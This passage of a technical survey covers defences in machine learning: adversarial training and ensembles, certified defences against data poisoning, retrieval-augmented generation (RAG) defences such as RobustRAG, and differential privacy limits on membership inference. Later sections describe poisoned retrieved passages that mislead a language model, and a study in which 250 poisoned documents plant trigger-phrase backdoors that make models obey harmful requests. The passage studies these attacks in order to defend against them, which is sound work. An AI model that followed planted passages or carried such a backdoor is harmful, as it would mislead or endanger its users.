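Fort found a bug in the first version of the evaluation that let the attack change pixels by up to ten times the permitted amount. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image. The figures above come from the revised version of February 2025, which corrects this. For the new attack, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and compared them with the originals using a separate program, a simple check that would have caught the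 bug.

The defence still shows little robustness in the corrected results, but these do not cover Fort and Lakshminarayanan's larger models, which combined the method with adversarial training. The original paper reported higher figures for those models. Outside researchers could not attack them because the models and their training code were not public.

### Adversarial training and what an ensemble adds

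Adversarial training is the main defence of this kind that has held up without a mathematical guarantee. The model learns from adversarial examples, and these have to be fresh, because examples that fooled an earlier version of the model may no longer fool the current one. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model on a handful of images, usually with a few steps of PGD, and then adjusts the weights to reduce

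loss on the unaltered images + ρ × loss on the altered images,

where ρ sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. The attack and the adjustment pull in opposite directions: the attack looks for the worst alteration within the allowed perturbation size, and the adjustment makes that alteration less harmful.

A defender can harden an ensemble's members separately and combine them afterwards, or harden them together by attacking the ensemble's averaged prediction and updating every member. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared both options with a single larger model, because two models have twice as many weights as one and extra weights alone improve robustness somewhat. The larger model was 1.5 times as wide as the standard one, which gave it roughly as many weights as a pair. All the hardened models were trained on CIFAR-10 with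 ρ = 1, against seven-step attacks of size 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after 500 steps of PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended model | 95 | 4 |
| Two undefended models | 95 | 2 |
| One hardened model | 84 | 44 |
| One larger hardened model | 85 | 47 |
| Two models hardened together | 87 | 52 |

The jointly hardened pair had five percentage points more robust accuracy and two points more clean accuracy than one larger model of about the same total size. Two models hardened separately reached only 47% robust accuracy, the same as the larger model, so the benefit came from training them together. Pairing two undefended models gave no benefit.

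Joint training seems to produce members that depend on one another. Grefenstette and colleagues also hardened an ensemble of four and examined its members individually. The members' clean accuracies ranged from 49% to 79%, which is poor for CIFAR-10, and their robust accuracies from 24% to 44%. Together, the four reached 88% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. This may be because each member is most confident on the images it can classify correctly under attack, so the average favours the members likely to be right, but Grefenstette and colleagues did not test this.

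They tested for gradient masking. Converting scores to probabilities can flatten the gradients, so they also attacked the four-member ensemble through its members' raw scores, and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. In another version they averaged the raw scores, which removes the conversion from both the defence and the attack, and robust accuracy was still 49%. Because these attacks took account of how the ensemble worked, the result is more convincing than most from that period. However, the comparison is from 2018 and covers one dataset and one family of networks.

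Even with the pair, clean accuracy was eight percentage points lower than an undefended model's. Training takes perhaps nine times as much computation, because a seven-step attack adds seven gradient calculations to every update of the weights, and the update itself has to process both unaltered and altered images. In use, a pair needs about twice the computation of one standard-sized model. Going from two members to four doubled that again with very little benefit, since both ensembles scored 52% under a 20-step attack.

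*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* offers a theory of when combining models should help. Each member has a voting weight, and the ensemble's margin on an image is the total weight of the members that vote for the correct label minus the weight behind the most popular wrong label. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues look for the members and weights that maximise the smallest margin across all training images and all allowed alterations. If this smallest margin is above zero, no allowed attack on the training images can succeed.

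They prove exactly when this is possible. With two labels, the condition is that for every weighting of the altered images, at least one available classifier is right on more than half of the total weight by some fixed margin. A member that is barely better than guessing can therefore still be useful, provided that others do well where it does badly. The theorem covers only training images, so it does not show how well the ensemble will do on new ones. In their experiments, the resulting ensembles outperformed both earlier ensembles and large single models, which agrees with the 2018 comparison.

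### Results from 2026

Voting weights let strong members outvote weak ones, but many current systems combine models without a vote. A multimodal model, which answers questions about images, may have several vision encoders that pass their descriptions of a picture to one language model, because different encoders capture different details. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, examined how using several encoders affects the robustness of LLaVA, an open multimodal model. They scored its captions by their similarity to human-written ones.

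| Vision encoders | Score on unaltered images | Score under attack, size 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a standard encoder | 126 | 12 |
| AdvXL-G, a hardened encoder | 110 | 93 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 126 | 18 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H, another hardened encoder | 109 | 94 |

Adding CLIP to the hardened encoder improved captions of ordinary images but removed nearly all the robustness. The same happened when the model answered questions about images. A second hardened encoder added about one point. Malik and colleagues conclude that such a combination is only about as robust as its weakest encoder.

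This happened even though the two encoders hardly shared any adversarial examples. Images prepared against the CLIP model left the AdvXL-G model's score at 110, the same as on unaltered images. Low transfer did not help because the attack targeted the whole system and only had to corrupt one of the descriptions. The language model had presumably learned to rely mainly on CLIP, the more informative encoder when there is no attack. Malik and colleagues followed gradients through the whole model, including the encoders, and the combination contains no randomness or sorting that would hide those gradients. This was therefore a fair test by an attacker with full knowledge, although it covered only 500 images per dataset.

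Tests on network intrusion detectors were much less demanding. These detectors use summaries of network traffic to flag malicious connections, which an attacker tries to pass off as normal. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight attack methods to prepare adversarial examples on one neural network, then tried them on other detectors. Ordinary ensembles let through 52% to 60% of these examples, depending on how they combined their members. Single models retrained on adversarial examples let through 25% on average, and an ensemble of retrained members let through 3%. For undefended single models, the paper gives an average of 41% in one place and 56% in another.

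The drop to 3% probably overstates what the ensemble contributed. Alatawi built the ensemble from LightGBM, a decision-tree method that was the best of the retrained models, so the average of 25% is not the right baseline. On the paper's combined measure of accuracy and robustness, which runs from 0 to 1, LightGBM alone scored 0.95 and the ensemble 0.98.

None of the attacks was adaptive, either, meaning that none targeted the ensemble itself. The same eight methods produced the altered records for both training and testing. A companion classifier correctly identified the method behind a record 97% of the time, so each method evidently leaves a recognisable trace. The ensemble may have learned to spot those traces, in which case an attacker with a new method could do much better. The attacks also altered the numerical summaries directly, whereas an attacker on a real network would have to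 send traffic that produces those numbers.

Other recent ensembles try to avoid the extra computation of adversarial training altogether. In *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three "student" models learn to imitate the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each label. A setting called temperature first spreads these probabilities more evenly across the labels. Each student has a different arrangement of temperatures for the wrong labels, and the ensemble averages the students' raw scores. The aim is similar to ADP's. The method needs little memory because the students can train one after another. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.8%, slightly above the teacher's 90.3%.

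Naseem and colleagues ran four standard attacks with access to the weights, using a large perturbation size of 0.1 for three of them. On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack fooled the ensemble on 34.9% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The ten-step basic iterative method succeeded on 40.5%, and ten-step PGD on 88.7%. These last two attacks used the same perturbation and step sizes, and usually differ only in that PGD starts from a random point near the image instead of the image itself. The large gap between their success rates suggests gradient masking around the original image. The fourth attack, by Carlini and Wagner, succeeded every time. It searches for the smallest change that works and need not stay within a fixed limit, so its 100% is not directly comparable with the other figures.

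Combining the students made almost no difference. On average, the individual students failed on 36.4% of images under the single-step attack and 87.8% under PGD, within two percentage points of the three combined. Any resistance the method has therefore comes from how each student is trained. The attacks were white-box, but none was designed for this defence. An attacker who started from several random points or ran PGD for more than ten steps would probably fool it more often.

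## Voting among models trained on separate data

Most of the ensembles described so far train every member on the same data, so one poisoned record can corrupt all of them. If each member instead trains on its own share of the data, a poisoned record can corrupt only one vote. Counting the votes then shows how many records an attacker would need to poison to change the result, however cleverly those records are designed.

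### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, based a defence on this count. It has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training record, meaning a number that depends only on the record's own content, and use it to assign the record to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one member on each part.
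3. Run every member on a new input and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

The hash keeps the parts independent. If the defender instead assigned records to the parts in turn, inserting one record at the top would push every later record into a different part and change every member. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same member. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records within each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

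To prove the certificate, suppose label A wins with a votes and label B comes second with b. Inserting or removing one record changes one part and therefore at most one member. In the worst case, that member switches from A to B, so A loses a vote and B gains one. After r insertions or removals, A has at least a − r votes and B has at most b + r, so A still wins if a − b is greater than 2r. Every other label starts at least as far behind as B, so none of them can overtake A either.

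If 50 members cast 34 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 4 for other labels, inserting or removing ten records leaves "cat" with at least 24 votes and "dog" with at most 22, so the answer cannot change. An eleventh record could produce a tie at 23, and "cat" would then win only if it came first in the fixed tie-breaking order.

Altering a record amounts to removing the original and inserting a new version. The new version may have a different hash and land in a different part, so one alteration can change two members. The vote in the example therefore withstands ten insertions but only five alterations.

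The proof assumes nothing about how the poison works. It holds even if a single bad record takes complete control of a member, and even if the attacker knows the hash and chooses which members to corrupt. It also applies to inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. The defender does not need a clean copy of the data, because the argument works from the poisoned data to the clean data as well as the reverse. If no set of ten changes to the current data could alter an answer, removing up to ten poisoned records would not alter it either.

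### More parts, less data for each

With k members, the gap between two labels cannot exceed k votes, so no certificate can cover more than k/2 changes. A defender who wants larger certificates needs more parts, and each member then learns from fewer records. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 categories). The last column below gives the number of insertions or removals at which the ensemble could still certify correct answers for half the test images.

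| Dataset | Parts | Records per part | Clean accuracy of one member (%) | Clean accuracy of the vote (%) | Certified changes for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
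| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a model trained on only 20 of them is right half the time, and a vote among 3,000 such models is right 93% of the time. Photographs are much harder, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70% even when the training data is split into only 50 parts. The ordinary ensembles in the diversity experiments reached about 94%, but they used larger networks and trained them on all the data.

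Members that learn more from each record would ease this trade-off. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every member can train on all the images without their labels and use only the labels from its own part. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version of this method reached 89.0% clean accuracy and certified half the test images against 392 changed labels. Changing a label affects only one member, because a record's label does not determine which part it is assigned to. However, the defender has to be sure that the attacker did not tamper with the images.

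*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on all defences against poisoning. If a learner needs n clean records to make accurate predictions, then a training set of N records can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n, and no more. If this is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its members use the most data-efficient learning method.

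### Training sets that overlap

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a certificate for ordinary bagging, whose random samples can overlap. When the attacker has poisoned only a few records, most small samples contain none of them. If the attacker alters r of n records and each sample contains m, the chance that a sample includes an altered record is 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵐ. The prediction is safe if this chance is less than half the gap between the top two labels' shares of the vote. If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training records are altered and each sample contains 100 records, the chance is 15.4%, so the winning label needs a lead of about 31 percentage points.

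This certificate has a small chance of being wrong because it concerns the vote over all possible samples, which can only be estimated. Nobody could train that many members, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 and used their votes for the estimate. They set the chance of even one wrong certificate among 10,000 test images at 0.1%. With samples of 100 digits, they certified correct answers for 91.1% of the MNIST test images against 100 inserted, removed or altered records.

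Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, tested partition aggregation on the same digits. With 1,200 parts, it certified 92.1% of the images against 100 insertions or removals. But altering a record can count as both a removal and an insertion, so 100 alterations can count as 200 changes. Partition aggregation certified 86.5% of the images against 200 changes, so bagging was stronger against an attacker who alters existing records. On CIFAR-10, partition aggregation did better. Wang and colleagues report that it certified 46% of the images against 10 poisoned records and 34% against 20, while bagging and a closely related method certified under 40% and under 25%. They also object that the chance of error in bagging's certificates adds up as a system receives new inputs.

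Finite aggregation lets the training sets overlap in a fixed pattern. It uses a hash to split the data into k × d small parts and gives each part to d of the k × d members. Each member trains on d parts, so it still uses 1/k of the data. A poisoned record now reaches d members, but there are d times as many votes, so it affects the same share of the vote as before.

The improvement comes from accounting for how those d members vote. Against partition aggregation, an attacker can aim each poisoned record at a member that votes for the winner, which shrinks the gap by two. In finite aggregation, a record reaches a fixed group of members, some of which probably already vote for the runner-up. Suppose a record reaches 16 members, of which 11 vote for the winner, 4 for the runner-up and 1 for another label. Switching all 16 votes to the runner-up shrinks the gap by 11 × 2 + 1 = 23 instead of 32.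 To certify a prediction against r changes, the defender adds up the r largest reductions and checks that the gap exceeds their sum.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, with each member learning from either a 50th or a 250th of the data.

| Method | Share of data per member | Members | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified against 10 changes (%) | Certified against 20 changes (%) |
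|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | 1/50 | 50 | 70.2 | 46.4 | 19.4 |
| Finite aggregation | 1/50 | 1,600 | 70.4 | 50.3 | 19.9 |
| Partition aggregation | 1/250 | 250 | 55.8 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Finite aggregation | 1/250 | 4,000 | 55.9 | 46.5 | 37.6 |

Splitting the training data into smaller shares helps only against larger attacks. Moving from 50 parts to 250 lowers clean accuracy by 14 percentage points. It also slightly reduces certified accuracy at 10 changes, but raises it from 19% to 34% at 20. Finite aggregation adds up to four points to certified accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, but needs considerably more computation. Levine and Feizi needed about 1.5 minutes to train one CIFAR-10 member on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 50 members take 75 minutes and 1,600 take 40 hours.

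Random overlap is riskier when the attacker knows which records went into which sample, because some records will by chance be in several samples and the attacker can target those. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculated certificates for fixed collections of samples. With 50 members on CIFAR-10, ordinary bagging could certify nothing once the attacker could make five changes.

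Hash bagging replaces random sampling with one or more hash functions. Each function divides the whole dataset into non-overlapping parts, so an inserted record reaches at most one member per function. The defender can choose any number of members and any sample size, whereas in partition aggregation the number of members determines the sample size. In practice this freedom added little, because certified robustness was highest when the samples together used each record exactly once, which makes hash bagging the same as partition aggregation.

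### One prediction or a whole test set

All the certified percentages so far come from checking test images one at a time, so the attacker can use a different set of poisoned records against each image. This is the right test if the attacker cares about one decision, such as whether a filter lets through a particular message. An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy has to use one set of poisoned records against every input.

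Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two test images. If the attacker can poison enough training data to change either prediction but not both, checking each image separately certifies 0% accuracy, although accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

To certify the whole test set, Chen and colleagues calculate the largest number of predictions that a single attack can change. This is an optimisation problem over which members the attacker corrupts, within a set limit. Solving it exactly takes too long for large test sets with ten categories, so they split the test images into batches, find the worst attack on each and add up the changed predictions. The total may overstate but cannot understate what one attacker could do, because a real attack must use the same poison against every batch.

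With 50 members and ten changes on CIFAR-10, checking images separately gave a certified accuracy of 47.1%, and checking them in batches raised it to 51.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, checking in batches raised the figure from 82.5% to 83.9%. Both calculations use the same members and votes, so the gain requires no further training.

### Combining answers from separate documents

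The same count works for documents that a language model reads to answer a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. An attacker who gets a false page into the search results can mislead the model without changing its training data. In a standard example, a planted passage makes the model answer that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain.

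Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. If the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker inserts one, the lowest-ranked genuine passage drops out and nine genuine ones remain. Suppose five of the nine lead to the right answer and three to the same wrong one. The attacker's passage can add one vote to the wrong answer, but the right answer still wins five to four. Here the gap shrinks by only one vote per inserted passage, because the initial count already excludes the passage the attacker displaced.

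Free text is harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways around this:

- **Keywords.** The system extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords the attacker could push above or below the threshold, generate an answer for every possible combination and take the worst.
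- **Next-token probabilities.** The model calculates the probabilities of the next token separately for each passage, and the system adds them up. One passage can contribute at most 1 to any token's total, so a large enough lead is safe. If the lead is too small, the system can fall back on the token that the model would choose without any passages.

Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on questions about recent news, with one malicious passage among ten. They certified 71% of multiple-choice answers and, using the keyword method, 38% of short written answers. Without an attack, the keyword method was 71% accurate, compared with 69% for the undefended model. Two actual attacks reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 5% and 16%, but the keyword method still answered 72% of questions correctly under both. Its accuracy against the best possible attack therefore lies between 38% and 72%,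 though this range is based on only 100 questions. With five malicious passages out of ten, the certified figure falls to zero.

The defence made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower, much less than the tenfold slowdown one might expect, because each prompt contains only one passage. Separating the passages also lowers the quality of answers, for much the same reason as in partition training. A model that sees one passage at a time cannot combine facts from different pages. Putting several passages in each group helps, but one malicious passage then spoils the whole group's answer.

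Later defences try to keep the certificate without this restriction. In *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), the model first answers from each document alone, and a second model judges which answers contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict and generates a final answer from that set. It breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. This helps if search rankings are trustworthy, but Xiang and colleagues had deliberately ignored rankings because attackers can manipulate them.

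*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating many separate answers. It forms every group of n texts from the K retrieved, represents each group as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and picks the group at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of all the groups. This works only if most groups contain no poisoned text. With pairs drawn from ten texts, two poisoned texts leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21, which is fewer than half. On one dataset with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Its certificate is weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits only how far poison can move the combined representation, and a small movement may still change the model's answer.

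*RAGSentinel* (2026) filters out documents whose internal representations in a separate model look unusual. It too requires most of the documents to be genuine, and it assumes that the attacker has no access to the separate model. RobustRAG's certificates hold even when the attacker knows everything about the system.

### Certificates and the 250 poisoned documents

The numbers of poisoned training examples that these defences are certified to withstand look small next to the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors in language models. Partition aggregation certified half of the MNIST images against more than 400 insertions, but half of the CIFAR-10 images against only nine. The absolute number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack worked when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Raising the number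 of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

An attacker could plausibly place far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text used in a training run. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful, so 250 documents may not be enough to compromise a finished product.

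To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, a defender needs a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 members even if they all agree. If the votes split as in the earlier example, 34 to 12 out of 50, the defender would need more than 1,100 members. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 members would give each member 520 million. Souly and colleagues used 20 tokens per weight, and by that rule 520 million tokens is the right amount for a model with 26 million weights, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model they tried.

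Five hundred members of that size have 13 billion weights between them and would take about as much computation to run as the single large model. The main obstacle is the weakness of the members rather than computation. Language models owe much of their ability to their size and to the amount of text they learn from, and a vote among very weak models does not restore that ability. The CIFAR-10 results show the same problem on a small scale. A defender could give every member 13 billion weights, but running the ensemble would then take 500 times as much computation, and each member would still learn from only a 500th of the text.

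Generating text adds another difficulty, because the members would have to vote on every token, and a certificate for a whole answer requires a safe lead at every step. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes that little earlier work had addressed poisoning certificates for generated text, and presents the first for instruction following, preference training and an agent's choice of tools. Such certificates are more practical for the later stages of training, where datasets are smaller and all the members can start from one pretrained model. But poison in the pretraining data would then reach every member, and the vote would not protect against it.

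A much smaller ensemble might still make poisoning harder, even without a useful certificate. The proof assumes that one document can corrupt a member, but 100 were not enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Suppose five members would otherwise agree, and each takes between 100 and 250 documents to corrupt. An attacker who needs to corrupt three of them must place between 300 and 750 documents, with enough in each of those members' training data. This extrapolates from models trained on complete datasets, and members trained on a fifth of the text could be easier to corrupt.

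## What differential privacy lets an attacker learn

Partition aggregation lets each record affect only one member of an ensemble, whereas differential privacy lets each record affect the whole model and adds randomness to hide that record's effect.

### The definition

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

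P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whichever of the two comes first, and for every set S of models that training could produce. In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, and then add at most δ. S could be all the models that correctly complete the sentence "The patient in room 12 has". The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the random choices made during training. The factor e^ε grows quickly: it is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and almost 3,000 for ε = 8.

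*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) illustrates ε with a survey method from 1965. Each person secretly flips a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer according to the second coin. A person therefore says "yes" 75% of the time if that is the true answer and 25% of the time if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Because δ is 0, the guarantee is called pure DP.

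A positive δ allows outcomes that exceed the e^ε limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes the worst case. For each record, a procedure might have probability δ of producing an output that could not occur without that record, which would reveal the record with certainty. With n records, the expected number exposed is δ × n, so the usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n. With 50,000 records, δ = 10⁻⁵ is only half of 1/n, and the expected number exposed is 0.5. The common methods that add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise avoid this failure. They exceed the e^ε limit only for rare outcomes, and a somewhat larger ε covers most of those.

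Some researchers define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so Ponomareva and colleagues consider the guarantee under this definition roughly twice as strong for the same ε. Values of ε are comparable only if they are based on the same definition of neighbours.

### The limit on membership inference

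The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. However an attacker decides whether a record was in the training data, the method sorts all possible models into those that make the attacker answer "yes" and those that lead to "no". Let S be the "yes" models. If the record was in the data, the attacker answers "yes" with probability P[M(D) ∈ S], which is the true positive rate. If it was not, the probability is P[M(D′) ∈ S], the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

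true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

For ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can identify at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%, of members, compared with 1% by random guessing.

Applying the same argument to the "no" answers gives another limit, which matters when the false positive rate is high:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false positive rate).

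At a false positive rate of 50%, the first formula gives a limit of 369%, which has no effect because it is above 100%, and the second gives 93%. Both limits always hold, so the lower one applies.

These limits assume a very well-informed attacker. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) describes an attacker who knows the training procedure and every record in the dataset except one, and lacks only the fact they want to learn about that record. Real attackers usually know much less.

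An attacker may also suspect, before seeing the model, that a particular record was in the data. Under pure DP, seeing the model can multiply the odds of this by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, a probability of 1% can rise to at most 6.9%, and one of 50% to at most 88%. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes that the organisation holding the data first decide what odds it could accept, then calculate the ε that guarantees them.

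### How one pair of numbers can mislead

At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two limits allow an attacker to identify up to 99.97% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. This could reasonably suggest that such a model has almost no protection.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025; IEEE SatML 2026) examines a training run with this same (8, 10⁻⁵) guarantee. The run used DP-SGD, the standard method of DP training, to produce a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.4% accuracy. Gomez and colleagues calculated the limits on an attacker's success from the details of the training procedure instead of from the pair (8, 10⁻⁵). At a false positive rate of 1%, no attacker can identify more than about 22% of members, and at 10% the limit is 61%.

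Both analyses are correct. A training procedure satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs, because a larger δ allows a smaller ε. The same run also satisfies DP with ε = 2.42 and δ = 0.112. Nobody would publish such a large δ, but at a 1% false positive rate this pair limits the attacker's true positive rate to 11.2 × 1% + 11.2%, or about 22%. Each pair gives the tightest limit at some false positive rates and a loose one at others. By convention, researchers publish a pair with a tiny δ, which gives only a loose limit on the attacks they usually care about.

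Comparing values of ε can also mislead. Kulynych points out in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* that a procedure with Gaussian noise and ε = 8 can be more private than one with ε = 6, if the first figure is for δ = 10⁻⁹ and the second for δ = 10⁻⁵. Developers usually choose δ according to the size of their dataset, so this problem affects many comparisons between papers.

Relying on one pair can also reduce accuracy. Developers often choose the noise to achieve a certain ε, then work out what that ε implies about attacks. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) instead chose the noise directly from the acceptable attack rates, which reduced the noise needed by up to half. In a test that adapted GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, this raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points at the same level of risk.

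### Gaussian differential privacy

In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) replaced the pair (ε, δ) with a curve that gives the highest true positive rate an attacker can achieve at each false positive rate. They also introduced a family of these curves, each specified by a single number, μ.

The curves come from a guessing game. Someone draws one number from one of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. One is centred on 0 and the other on μ, and the player has to guess which of them the number came from. A training procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if membership inference against it is at least as hard as this game. As a formula,

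true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve centred on 0 falls below x.

The DP-SGD run on CIFAR-10 has μ = 1.57. To keep false positives at 1%, the player must guess "the curve on the right" only when the number is above 2.33. If the number really comes from the curve centred on 1.57, it has to land 0.76 above the centre to pass that threshold, which happens 22% of the time. (A table in the paper lists μ = 1.3 for what seems to be the same run, which would lower the limit to 15%.)

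The simplest procedure that satisfies the definition adds Gaussian noise to a statistic. If one record can change the statistic by at most Δ, noise with a standard deviation of Δ/μ is enough. For example, one person can change a count of patients by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives μ = 0.5.

The table combines figures from Gomez and colleagues with conversions by Kulynych and Honkela.

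| μ | Equivalent ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Most members an attacker can identify at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 5.6% | 20.4% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 13.8% | 37.2% | 76.4% |

Experts disagree about which of these rows are acceptable. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and any ε up to 10 reasonable for machine learning, a range that includes the last row of the table. They rely partly on evidence that known attacks do much worse than the theory allows.

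### The debate over reporting

Gomez and colleagues want researchers to report μ for DP-SGD and similar methods. They argue that a good summary should be short, rank procedures correctly and lose little information about the procedures people use. To measure how much information is lost, they calculate how far the true curve's error rates would have to shift before the summary was no longer too pessimistic. For the CIFAR-10 run, the shift is 0.1 percentage points for μ and 21.7 for the pair (8, 10⁻⁵). As a rule of thumb, μ describes DP-SGD to within one percentage point if training takes at least 400 steps and the noise is at least twice the cap on each example's gradient.

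Some early work on μ used approximations that could make a procedure look more private than it was. Gomez and colleagues calculate the smallest μ whose limit holds at every false positive rate, so any error in their figure overstates the privacy loss.

They also list procedures for which μ works badly:

- **Pure DP procedures such as the coin-flip survey.** A survey of this kind with ε = 2 limits the attacker to 7.4% true positives at 1% false positives. The smallest valid μ is 2.36, which would allow 51%.
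- **Procedures known only by one pair with a positive δ.** They might be the kind that exposes a record outright, so no finite μ is certain to be valid.
- **Noisy votes that reveal only the winner.** PATE, which combines models trained on separate private data, relies on these. Nobody has found a general formula for their curve.

Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, have since narrowed the last gap. They found the smallest μ valid for the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random but strongly favours those with high scores. This mechanism is equivalent to a noisy vote with one particular type of noise. They also proved the best conversion to μ from zero-concentrated DP, another way of stating privacy guarantees, which the US Census Bureau uses.

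Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) show in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that μ can rank procedures wrongly. They compare Gaussian noise with Laplace noise of the same variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. At a 1% false positive rate, Laplace noise protects better, limiting the attacker's true positive rate to 2.7%, compared with 5.3% for Gaussian noise. At a 25% false positive rate, Gaussian noise protects better, with a limit of 51% compared with 63% for Laplace. But μ is 0.71 for Gaussian noise and 1.03 for Laplace, which suggests that Gaussian noise is better at every false positive rate. Reporting ε at a tiny δ suggests the opposite, since it gives 4.49 for Gaussian noise and 1 for Laplace.

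Their alternative is to state a false positive rate and report the pure-DP ε that would set the same limit at that rate. In 2021 the Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for its redistricting data, and critics doubted that such a large ε gave any protection. The guarantee is equivalent to a pure-DP ε of 4.25 at a 1% false positive rate and 2.94 at 5%. For the CIFAR-10 run with ε = 8, the equivalent is about 3.1 at 1% and 1.8 at 10%. These figures are easy to compare with existing guidance, but they depend on the chosen false positive rate, much as ε depends on δ, and an organisation could choose a rate that makes its protection look stronger. Terada and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the range of equivalent ε values over a stated interval of false positive rates.

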